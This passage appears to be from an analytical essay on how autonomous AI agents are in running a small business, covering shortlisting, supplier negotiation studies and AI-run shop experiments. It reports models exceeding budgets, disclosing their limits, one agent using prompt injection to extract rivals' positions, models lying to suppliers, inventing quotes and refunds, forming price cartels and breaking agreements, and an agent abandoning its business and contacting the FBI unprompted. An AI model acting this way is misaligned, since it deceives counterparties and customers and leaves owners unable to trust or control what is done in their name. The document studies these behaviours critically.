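| Tool call | How the program carries out a function, including the tool and its inputs | It picks a supplier directory and the search terms |
| Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues, and what it does next | It runs the loop above |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | It writes its own program for bargaining with forty factories at once |

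People give up a little more control at each level. With a router, people decide how each function works, and the system decides when to use it. With a multi-step agent, people decide only which functions exist. At the highest level, the system can create new functions itself.

The colander agent belongs on the fourth level of the scale, which measures control over the program rather than the absence of people. Even if the agent ran the firm unsupervised for three months, it would not be fully autonomous on this scale, because it would still be using tools that a programmer wrote.

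The lowest level seems too low for the workflow, which falls there because the program runs the same next step whatever the model writes. The model proposes the ten products the owner picks from, and it decides which three factories the owner will ever hear about. To a factory that wants the contract, that shortlist matters much more than the order of the program's steps.

### Four hundred suppliers and one approval

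A system that makes a shortlist can settle much of a decision before a person makes the final choice. Suppose a directory search finds 400 factories, the model cuts them to 3, and the owner picks one. The owner may well feel that they made the whole decision, even though the model had already ruled out 397 factories.

One way to compare the two contributions is to count in bits. A bit is the amount of choice in one yes-or-no question that divides the options in half, so choosing one option from eight takes three bits. In general, choosing one from *n* takes log₂ *n* bits. The arithmetic for the factories is:

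- choosing 1 of 400: log₂ 400 = 8.64 bits
- cutting 400 to 3: log₂ (400/3) = 7.06 bits
- choosing 1 of 3: log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits

The system settled 7.06 of the 8.64 bits, or about 82% of the narrowing, and the owner settled the remaining 18%. A shortlist of 20 would have left the owner 4.32 bits, exactly half, but the owner would have had to read about all 20 factories. The owner "makes the final choice" in both cases, but decides more when the shortlist is longer.

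Bits measure how far a choice narrows the options, but not how much the options matter. If 300 of the 400 factories work only in steel, ruling them out for a silicone colander accounts for 2 of the system's 7.06 bits, and any competent buyer would have done the same. The owner's choice among the remaining three factories accounts for only 1.58 bits, but if the owner knows that one of them locks its fire exits, choosing another is the most important decision in the search.

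The count also assumes that the owner is equally likely to pick any of the three. An owner who picks the first name on the list 90% of the time, and each of the others 5% of the time, contributes only about 0.57 bits on average. Whether such an approval is a real check also depends on what the owner can see and has time to read.

A more serious objection is that an ordinary spreadsheet can settle just as many bits. If the owner asks for the three cheapest factories that hold a particular safety certificate, a sorting function cuts 400 to 3, and nobody would call the spreadsheet autonomous, because the owner chose the rule and the software only applied it. The workflow's instruction to "choose the best 3", however, leaves the model to decide what "best" means. It might favour low prices, quick replies or factories with well-written English websites, and the owner may never find out which.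 The 7.06 bits measure the narrowing at this step, but whose choice it was also depends on who set the standard.

The owner can regain some of this choice without reading 400 entries. The workflow could require the model to state its criteria before it searches, or to include one factory from outside its preferred group. Those changes would make the standard visible but give the owner more work.

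### When the second premise holds

The second premise holds for one kind of chain, a fixed pipeline with a person at every join. A programmer sets the order in advance. After each step, the owner reads the result, decides whether it is good enough and passes it on. If something fails, the owner deals with it. People do all four joining jobs, so linking the steps doesn't let the machine choose the route, though the steps may still contain choices of their own.

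It is legitimate to repair the argument by adding its unspoken premise that a person controls every transition between steps. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst allow an argument to count as reasonable if stating its unspoken premises would make it valid. With this premise added, it follows that a chain of assisted steps is itself assisted.

Some real systems come close. One public template for n8n, a platform for building automations with little programming, checks an inbox every 15 minutes and has a model sort the messages into categories such as urgent or billing. The category determines which instructions the model follows to write a reply. The system saves the reply as a draft, and a person can decide whether to send it. The fit is still imperfect because the model's label selects the path, which makes it a router on Mitchell and colleagues' scale.

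A fixed route suits customs work better. An importer of colanders has to find the right tariff code, and the stages of that job hardly change from one product to the next. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) contrasts open-ended agents with designs that fix the stages and use a model only for narrow subtasks. Such designs give less variable results and are easier to debug, but a fixed route does not by itself put a person between the stages. If the pipeline runs overnight and files the code with customs in the morning, nobody was in charge of the chain while it ran, even though the model did not choose the route.

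How common fully supervised agents are depends on the sample. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners who had 86 agents in production or pilot use. They found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that developers gave up some capability to keep control. Their data date from April to November 2025, and they caution that the sample leans towards their own professional networks. Within ten steps, an agent could still write to several factories, compare their answers and make a counter-offer before anyone checked.

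*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) gives the defender less support. It reports that only 23.27% of 6,003 public n8n templates that use language models were simple chains running from start to finish. Most of the others branched, looped or had several separate parts. Branching alone doesn't mean that a model chose the route, since a programmer can write a rule such as "stop if the price is over $4". But explicit points for human approval were relatively uncommon. The study covers the templates' design, not their use, so some users may check the results in ways that the templates don't record.

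Keeping a person between every two steps also gets harder as chains grow. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step is less practical when there are more steps, and that experienced users, who tend to give the software more independence, may also bring harder tasks. Both figures probably overstate human involvement, because Claude sometimes reported it where there was none.

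The owner of the colander firm may therefore start by checking the work at all six joins, then drop the checks one at a time. Skipping the check between market research and the product idea seems harmless, and so does skipping the next. This resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which adding one stone never seems to turn a few scattered stones into a heap. That doesn't mean there are no heaps. Similarly, no particular skipped check makes the business autonomous, but that doesn't mean a firm with six checks is in the same position as a firm with none.

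The repaired premise also leaves the machine's choices within each step, such as which 3 of 400 factories to keep. Having a person between steps only prevents the chain from adding more. And it makes the business rather different from the one in Suleyman's test, because an owner who reads every result, carries it to the next step and sorts out every failure is doing much of the work that Suleyman expected the AI to do.

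## Negotiating with a manufacturer

Bargaining with the factory fits the word "assisted" least well of the seven steps in the colander business, because someone at the factory reacts to what the software does. A bad summary doesn't change the customer reviews, and an owner who dislikes a design can delete it. But if the system offers a factory $3.80, the factory's sales manager learns that the firm will pay at least that much, and the owner can't take that information back.

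Bargaining also calls for choices that don't come up in research or design. The system has to decide whether to raise its offer when the factory asks for $4.10, and whether to disclose the firm's budget when the sales manager asks about it. If it writes "we accept", she may buy silicone and book machine time that afternoon, whether or not a court would later find the message binding.

### $3,500 between two reservation prices

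Suppose the firm wants 5,000 colanders. The owner would pay at most $4.20 each, because above that the colander wouldn't be worth selling. The factory would accept no less than $3.50, because below that it would rather use its machines for something else. These limits are called reservation prices, and neither side knows the other's.

Both sides gain from any price between $3.50 and $4.20. The price determines how they divide the difference of $0.70 a colander, or $3,500 on the whole order. At $3.60, the firm gains $3,000 and the factory $500. At $4.10, those gains are reversed.

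The owner gives the system a mandate to pay at most $4.00. The sum then splits as follows:

- the whole range: ($4.20 − $3.50) × 5,000 = $3,500
- what the mandate secures for the firm if there is a deal: ($4.20 − $4.00) × 5,000 = $1,000
- what depends on the bargaining: ($4.00 − $3.50) × 5,000 = $2,500

The mandate protects the firm from a bad deal but leaves about 71% of the money to the software's discretion. It can also block a good deal. If the factory's reservation price were $4.10, a deal could still gain the two sides $500 between them, but the software could not pay more than $4.00 and would have to walk away or ask the owner for permission.

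### Three ways to divide the work

The owner could use the AI only to draft messages, then check, correct and send each one himself or herself. Alternatively, the owner could let the AI bargain directly with the factory, with a price limit of $4.00, and sign the final agreement. The AI could also bargain within the same limit and accept a deal on the firm's behalf.

| | AI drafts, owner sends | AI bargains, owner signs | AI bargains and commits |
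|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads a message before the factory does | The owner | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who decides when to concede | The owner, starting from the AI's draft | The AI | The AI |
| What the owner can stop | Any message | The final deal | Nothing, once the AI has accepted |
| How much of the $3,500 the AI can settle | None without the owner | $2,500, subject to a veto | $2,500 |

Drafting comes closest to assistance, though the draft may still influence the price. If the AI suggests opening at $3.70 and the owner, who knows little about silicone, sends that figure, the firm loses any chance of paying less. But the owner saw the figure and could have changed it.

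The signature in the middle column gives the owner less control over the price than it seems to. Suppose the AI negotiates a price of $3.95. That is worth $1,250 more to the firm than no deal, so the owner signs. The owner would also have signed at $3.65, which would have been worth $2,750. A person who can only accept or refuse will accept almost anything better than the alternative, so the AI's bargaining determines where in the range the price falls. The owner could tell the AI to try again, but the factory already knows that the firm will pay $3.95. The owner may also think $3.95 is a good result, not knowing that the factory would have accepted $3.50.

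A second quote would help the owner judge the price. Requiring the owner's signature is more useful for catching terms that the mandate doesn't cover. A deal at $3.80 is within the limit even if the factory wants full payment in advance and keeps the mould, but an owner who reads the contract can refuse it.

### Walmart's small suppliers

Large companies have used bargaining software for several years, mostly for purchases too small to justify a human buyer's time. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, around 20% of them had signed standard terms that had often not been negotiated. Hiring more buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than the better terms were worth, so Walmart turned to Pactum's chatbot, which bargains by text with suppliers' human representatives.

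Walmart's three-month pilot of negotiation software in Canada involved 89 suppliers and five Walmart buyers. It began with goods and services Walmart uses rather than sells, such as shopping carts and fleet services. The software reached agreement with 68% of the suppliers approached, according to a Harvard Business Review figure repeated by ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade conference.

People set the limits in these negotiations. Chain Store Age reported that Pactum's analysts started each project by mapping a "value function", which represents what the possible terms are worth to the buyer. Pactum's *Capture savings* says that customers set the rules and thresholds before launch, and that anything outside those limits goes to the customer's own staff.

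Companies differ on whether an AI can commit them to an agreement without human approval. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, reports that a human expert approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk, while Walmart's system negotiates replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. The center classes Walmart's system as fully autonomous even though it works within guardrails, so in this usage an AI can have a negotiating mandate and still be fully autonomous.

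According to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, roughly 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, and Pactum put Walmart's average saving at 3%. That saving is hard to interpret because a skilled buyer might have saved more, though Walmart would not have sent one to most of these suppliers.

Walmart has since expanded its use of the software. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart had deployed Pactum at scale for payment terms and price discounts. Pactum claims more than 50 large corporate customers, with $55 billion of spending under management, and says that one of them, Honeywell, has run over 2,500 "autonomous negotiations". These are the vendor's own figures, and not all of that spending is open to bargaining, but a 1% difference in price across $55 billion would be $550 million.

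### Buyers that exceed their budgets

Published experiments show more clearly what can go wrong, partly because researchers leave out many of the safeguards companies use. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over the prices of 50 products (cars, electronics and property). For each product, they tested five buyer budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and told the buyer to accept only deals within its budget. The models could bargain for up to 30 rounds, and the buyer could accept a deal without anyone's approval.

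Some models acting as buyers exceeded their budgets. The out-of-budget rate ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall, but it still had a rate of 2.73%. All the breaches happened when the budget was below the retail price.

These models are now old, and the limit was only a sentence in their instructions. The colander agent is better protected because its program refuses any action that exceeds the mandate, so the model could not accept $4.10 even if it tried. But the program can only enforce limits that somebody wrote down, and a check on the price would not stop it from agreeing to pay in advance.

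The size of the budget also affected how hard the models bargained. Buyers with generous budgets tended to accept a price as soon as it fell within the budget, even though they had been told to get the lowest price they could. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. The study's design may account for some of that difference, because a buyer whose budget is well below the retail price has to get a large discount to stay within it. Still, if the colander agent behaved the same way, raising its limit from $4.00 to $4.20 could increase the price the firm pays even if nothing changed at the factory.

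A few buyers paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked about their budget and they revealed it, although they had been told not to unless necessary. The seller then aimed for the budget instead of the retail price. If the colander firm's AI made a similar slip in a single message, the factory would know it could hold out for $4.00, and the $2,500 that the AI was supposed to bargain over would be at risk.

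*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a later study, also examines models without safeguards. Its agents bargain over supply contracts when each side has private information. They received the payoff formulas and probabilities, but no instructions on which contract to offer or how to learn from the other side's replies. The researchers deliberately left out approval layers, cost databases and human sign-off. The study is therefore a good test of whether a model can bargain coherently, but a poor guide to how often a company with those safeguards would end up with a bad contract.

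### How much the instructions matter

An owner who doesn't read every message can still try to control the bargaining by giving good instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) suggests that this can work. It describes a competition in which 253 participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then bargained with one another about 120,000 times over a tenancy, a job offer and the purchase of a chair. The agents could agree to a deal or walk away without consulting anyone, though no real goods or money were at stake. They all used GPT-4o-mini, so the differences in their results came largely from the prompts.

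Vaccaro and colleagues rated each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitive tactics). Warm agents reached deals more often but claimed less of the value in those deals. Dominant agents claimed more of the value when they reached a deal.

The choice of tone can therefore also be a choice about risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warm colander agent gets a deal 90% of the time at $3.90, while a colder one gets a deal 70% of the time at $3.75. The warm agent gains the firm $1,350 on average and the colder one $1,575, but the colder one leaves the firm without colanders three times as often. An owner who has promised a shop delivery before Christmas might well prefer the warm agent. If nobody tells the model about that promise, its choice of tone still determines how much risk the owner takes.

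The prompt with the best combined results instructed its agent to prepare before negotiating by analysing the other side and working out an acceptable price range and a point at which to walk away. The agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed. The person who wrote this prompt told the agent how to think about its limits but left it to work them out.

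The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, writing messages that the other side's model treated as instructions. These messages got other agents to reveal their bargaining positions. The colander agent would be vulnerable to this if the factory also used AI, because its mandate is in the record that the model reads before every action. The programmer could keep the $4.00 limit in separate code that rejects any higher offer, so that the model doesn't have the number in advance.

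Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) makes instructions look less powerful. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market where Claude bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Each agent had $100 to spend. After the interviews, the agents closed deals without the employees' approval, and nobody could intervene. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

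The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One person received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market as a study. In two of them, it randomly gave some people Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus 4.5, its best model at the time.

In Project Deal, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it, in a market where the median price was $12. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the price once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. But Project Deal was much smaller than Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, so it could have missed modest effects. Its instructions also came from short interviews, and a remark in an interview is weaker guidance than a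 prompt that someone spent days refining. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered for an experiment, and a factory has more reason to bargain hard.

People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people represented by Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku bought and sold for them. The owner's approval therefore seems like a weak check on price, because an owner who thinks a poor deal is fair has no reason to refuse it.

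The agents also chose to say things that were not obviously in their owners' interests. One, whose owner had asked it to write like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, advertised for a bike and announced that it had up to $100 to spend. It paid $65 for a bike listed at about $75, so the disclosure didn't prove costly. Another explained a late reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. The made-up excuse was harmless between colleagues arranging a day out with a dog, but an agent that invented a rival factory's quote of $3.60 would be making a false statement in the firm's name.

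### Accio from product idea to supplier

The colander firm wouldn't have to build its own negotiator. Alibaba sells an AI sourcing assistant, Accio, that covers much of the product chain. With an earlier version, according to TechTarget's *Alibaba unveils Accio Agent for global trade*, the user only had to enter a product concept to get a development plan, market insights, regulatory guidance and design specifications. Alibaba.com's own AI Mode can start before the user has a product concept. The company's app listing, *What is Alibaba.com?*, says that AI Mode helps users discover trends and develop product ideas, then vets suppliers, sends inquiries and negotiates "all in one flow".

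In March 2026, Alibaba International (2026) announced Accio Work, which assembles a team of specialised agents when a user gives it a goal. The agents can request quotations and negotiate with suppliers over several rounds. The user must explicitly approve high-stakes actions involving money or access to files. Caixin Global (2026) also reported an emphasis on user authorisation and said the product was only partly automated in regulated areas.

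Alibaba added a sourcing toolkit in July, and Digital Commerce 360 (2026) described how it works. The buyer enters requirements such as a target price, a specification and a delivery time. The agent finds suppliers, contacts several at once and compares their replies. It negotiates price, minimum quantities, sample costs and shipping day and night, within the buyer's limits. It can use one supplier's best terms as a reference point in talks with the others.

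The toolkit cannot close a deal. The user has to approve the price, the commercial terms and the purchase order before the order goes to the supplier, and has to confirm any payment. Kuo Zhang, the president of Alibaba.com, wrote that "the founder still makes the decision" and that the AI handles "the repetitive coordination". Digital Commerce 360 attributes these limits to Alibaba and doesn't describe a test of them.

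Accio would therefore negotiate for the colander firm, and the owner would sign the deal. Retail TouchPoints' *The Sourcing Tool That Works While You Sleep*, an article that reads like an advertisement, contrasts the toolkit with ordinary chatbots, which may draft a message to a supplier but leave someone to send it and follow up. With the toolkit, a founder can enter the requirements in the evening and have a comparison of the suppliers' answers by morning.

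Zhang is right about who makes the final commitment, but "coordination" understates what the agent does overnight. When it tells one factory that another has quoted $3.70, it is bargaining, and the sales manager will have reacted before the owner wakes up. Alibaba also says that the agent can "refine requirements as conversations evolve", which could mean filling in a missing measurement or changing what the buyer asked for. If a factory says that a thinner wall would save 20 cents, the owner would probably want to know before the agent revises the specification.

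Alibaba also runs the marketplace where the suppliers sell, so it has a stake in both sides of the deal. That gives a buyer reason to get a quote from somewhere else before approving the deal, though it isn't evidence that Accio bargains badly.

### Whether a mandate makes bargaining mere execution

A defender of the "no autonomy" claim can reply that the owner has already made the decisions that matter by approving the colander, setting the quantity and ruling out any price above $4.00, and that the software only carries out an instruction to buy as cheaply as possible. People in the trade talk this way too. An interview in the June 2026 issue of Procurement Magazine calls Pactum "the execution layer" that purchasing departments were missing and stresses that it works within defined rules, although the magazine called Pactum's negotiations autonomous a month later.

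The reply is right that a mandate limits the damage. With an enforced price limit of $4.00 each and an order of 5,000, the owner knows that the colanders won't cost more than $20,000. A company that buys shopping carts from hundreds of small suppliers may reasonably care more about that limit than about saving the last few cents on each contract.

But an instruction to get the lowest price doesn't determine what the agent should do next. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, forbids the buyer to accept a price above its reservation price, lower an offer it has already made or reveal its reservation price. Suppose the colander agent followed the same rules, had last offered $3.60, and the factory now wanted $3.90. The agent could accept, walk away or make any of 30 whole-cent offers from $3.60 to $3.89. All these moves obey the rules, and the best one depends on the factory's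 reservation price, which the agent can only guess.

The results also depend on which model does the bargaining. In Project Deal, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Opus also had the advantage on average. If bargaining only meant carrying out the owner's instructions, changing the model would hardly affect the price. The difference shows that those instructions had not settled the price, but it doesn't show that either model had goals of its own.

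A narrower mandate leaves the AI less to negotiate. A limit of $3.75 per colander would leave $1,250 open to negotiation, while a limit of $3.55 would leave only $250. But the owner doesn't know that the lowest price the factory will accept is $3.50. If the owner guesses $3.40 and sets the limit there, the AI can't make a deal.

Bargaining becomes carrying out instructions when the owner fixes the moves as well as the price limit. The owner could tell the system to offer $3.80 once and stop if the factory refuses, or to start at $3.50 and add ten cents a round until it reaches $4.00. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated shop, builds its suppliers this way. Fixed code decides every price and concession, and a language model only puts them into words. Such a system has no discretion over price, even within a wide range. It also can't respond if the sales manager offers $3.60 for a larger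 order, which is the kind of opportunity a firm would want a negotiator to notice.

The reply also assumes that a person set the limit. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) studies AI purchasing software that chooses its own price cap and how many agents bargain for a single purchase. More agents may find a better price, but according to the study, two could reach agreements at almost the same moment. If two factories each accepted an order for 5,000 colanders at $3.90, the firm would owe $39,000 instead of $19,500. Both prices would be under $4.00, and the combined order would still be within the owner's original mandate of up to 10,000 colanders.

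## Experiments in which an AI runs a business

Since 2025, researchers have put language models in charge of small businesses. The models must choose what to sell, find suppliers, set prices and handle problems. These experiments cover more of the product chain than the negotiation studies do. Most come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, began with a simulated vending machine and now have models running a real shop and a café.

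### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model could search the web, read and send emails, check its stock and bank balance, and keep notes. For physical jobs, such as filling the machine or emptying the cash box, the model instructed a second AI that stood in for a human worker.

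To buy stock, the model had to find the email addresses of real wholesalers. Its messages never reached them; instead, GPT-4o wrote the replies using information about each company from the web. The goods arrived in the simulation a few days later. A formula used the price, the weather, the day of the week and the choice of products to calculate how much customers bought. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the model failed to pay the daily fee ten days in a row.

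Each model had five runs. One person also played for five hours through the same interface, with no more preparation than the models. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at wholesale price.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 |
| Human, one run only | $844.05 | $844.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 |
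| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 |

In its best run, Sonnet tracked how fast each product sold and identified a weekend rise in sales, a pattern the human player missed. But much of its wealth was in unsold snacks, because it kept ordering new stock instead of using what was in storage. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash.

The failures usually began with a small misunderstanding. The model read the expected delivery date in a supplier's email and tried to fill the machine that morning, but the goods arrived later in the day. After making this mistake in its shortest run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported an "automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It repeatedly refused to continue its mission when prompted by an automatic message.

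Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and demanded $30,926.50 within one second, though the goods had arrived. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up in a similar way but recovered hundreds of messages later, when it noticed the date on an old email. Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models broke down because their memory had filled up, but found only a weak correlation (0.167) between the two. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

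These breakdowns are evidence against the models' competence, not their autonomy. Sonnet decided to close the business and contact the FBI without anyone suggesting either, much as a shopkeeper might decide in a panic to close a healthy shop.

### Suppliers who cheat

A later version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that it adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and that it scores a model only by its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes some suppliers that ask for unreasonable prices and others that use bait-and-switch tactics. The model's instructions tell it to maximise profit, warn it that payments are irreversible and give it full agency without user input.

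Scores have risen quickly. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017.59, beating Gemini 3 Pro's record of $5,478.16. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 took first place with an average of $11,181.87, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. A chart from Andon Labs' talk at the 2026 AI Engineer conference showed the scores of leading Western models rising by about $799 a month.

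Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. Opus 5 made about 18% of that, but an ordinary person with no experience of vending machines might do worse.

In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a round on 24 July 2026, the models knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, because each used a human pseudonym. The approximate balances below come from TechFeed, and the count of broken agreements in the same round comes from Vending Times, a trade publication.

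| Model | Final balance | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | $3,200 | 1 |

Some reports, including the one in Vending Times, say Opus 5's $11,182 came from this competition. TechFeed says it came from the runs Opus 5 played alone, which is more plausible because it explains how Opus 5 could hold the record and still finish second.

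All three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that the blogger Reece (2026) quotes. This made Sol the cheapest seller on the street. No person suggested the agreement or Sol's breach of it.

### Lying to get a better price

Models have lied to suppliers too. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% price cut, although it had been ordering from competitors. According to Claude World's summary of Andon Labs' findings, Opus 4.6 also cited rival quotes for crisps when no such quotes appeared in the simulation. It also told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel that charged $3.00 for water. Futurism reports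 that it sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

Later models differ in how much they deceive. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors had, and otherwise seemed to have dropped their deceptive tactics. It also made less money, but honesty may not be the whole reason, because it did worse on a separate test, Blueprint-Bench 2, too. The lying returned with Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was quoting less, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

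TechRepublic rightly cautions that a simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would act this way in a live business. A simulated supplier can't sue, and a model that recognises the simulation may treat a lie as a move in a game. Still, the owner of the colander firm might give an agent a similar instruction to make as much profit as possible. In the simulation, some models took that instruction as a reason to lie and Opus 4.8 mostly didn't, so the instruction alone didn't determine whether a model lied.

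### An office shop called Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claudius's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

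Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also had an email tool, which Anthropic explains could not send real emails. Andon Labs' staff received the messages and played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. They also restocked the office fridge. Claudius therefore chose goods and prices for real customers but never bargained with a real supplier.

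The shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when the six-pack cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and, for a time, told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. An employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when 99% of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

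On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. It then recorded a meeting with the team that never took place, in which they had supposedly explained everything as an April Fool's joke. Claudius went back to work after that, having recovered without much help but by relying on a meeting it had invented.

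Claudius's best-known business ideas came partly from employees. One asked for a tungsten cube, which started the demand for metal, and another suggested taking pre-orders, which Claudius launched as its "Custom Concierge" service. Human shopkeepers get ideas from customers too, but these two ideas should not count as the model's unprompted choices.

### Seven machines and a $1 Cybertruck

By August 2025, AI agents were running seven vending machines at AI companies and similar firms, with total sales of more than $14,000. The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy. When an agent asked, Andon Labs' employees helped with orders and restocking for a fee. A person had to complete every purchase. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that no agent made a meaningful profit, "despite regular intervention" by the company.

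One agent launched a happy hour that priced everything at $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It didn't work out that it owed goods worth roughly $493,000 against $40 of revenue until someone questioned the finances. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

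Human approval of purchases prevented some losses. Somebody copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a person still had to place it. But the approval came too late to stop the agent from making the promise. If the colander agent promised a shop 2,000 colanders for $1 each, the owner could refuse to ship them but would still have an angry customer.

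### More tools and an AI chief executive

In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It got a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on this phase, says the company withheld a payment tool so that Claudius would always check with a human before buying. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

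One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Its customers, Anthropic's staff, had also grown tired of pressing it for discounts, so some of the improvement may have come from the job becoming easier.

Anthropic also put Claudius under an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, so the second AI was a weak check on the first.

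People still carried goods and stacked shelves, but that work has little bearing on who made the decisions. They also caught the agents' mistakes. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 forbids such deals. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, before another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire. In both cases the model dropped the plan itself, but it wouldn't have known to do so without the employee's correction.

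Wall Street Journal reporters who tested a machine in their newsroom talked it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A shop with $100,000

Andon Labs then decided that vending machines were "too easy" for the newest models, according to a post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card.

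Luna, an AI that runs a shop in San Francisco, was told to do whatever it wanted with the space and turn a profit. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna chose the concept, the stock and the prices, hired the staff and commissioned a mural. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report that draws on Bloomberg, adds that Luna found decorators on Yelp, briefed them by telephone, paid them and left a review.

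People made some of the main decisions behind Luna's shop, so Petersson's description of these businesses as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026) goes too far. The founders decided to open a shop and signed a lease that commits them to $270,000 in rent over three years, 2.7 times Luna's whole budget. Andon Labs obtained the permits, legally employs the two shop workers and guarantees their pay, and people sort out the wages when Luna cancels a shift.

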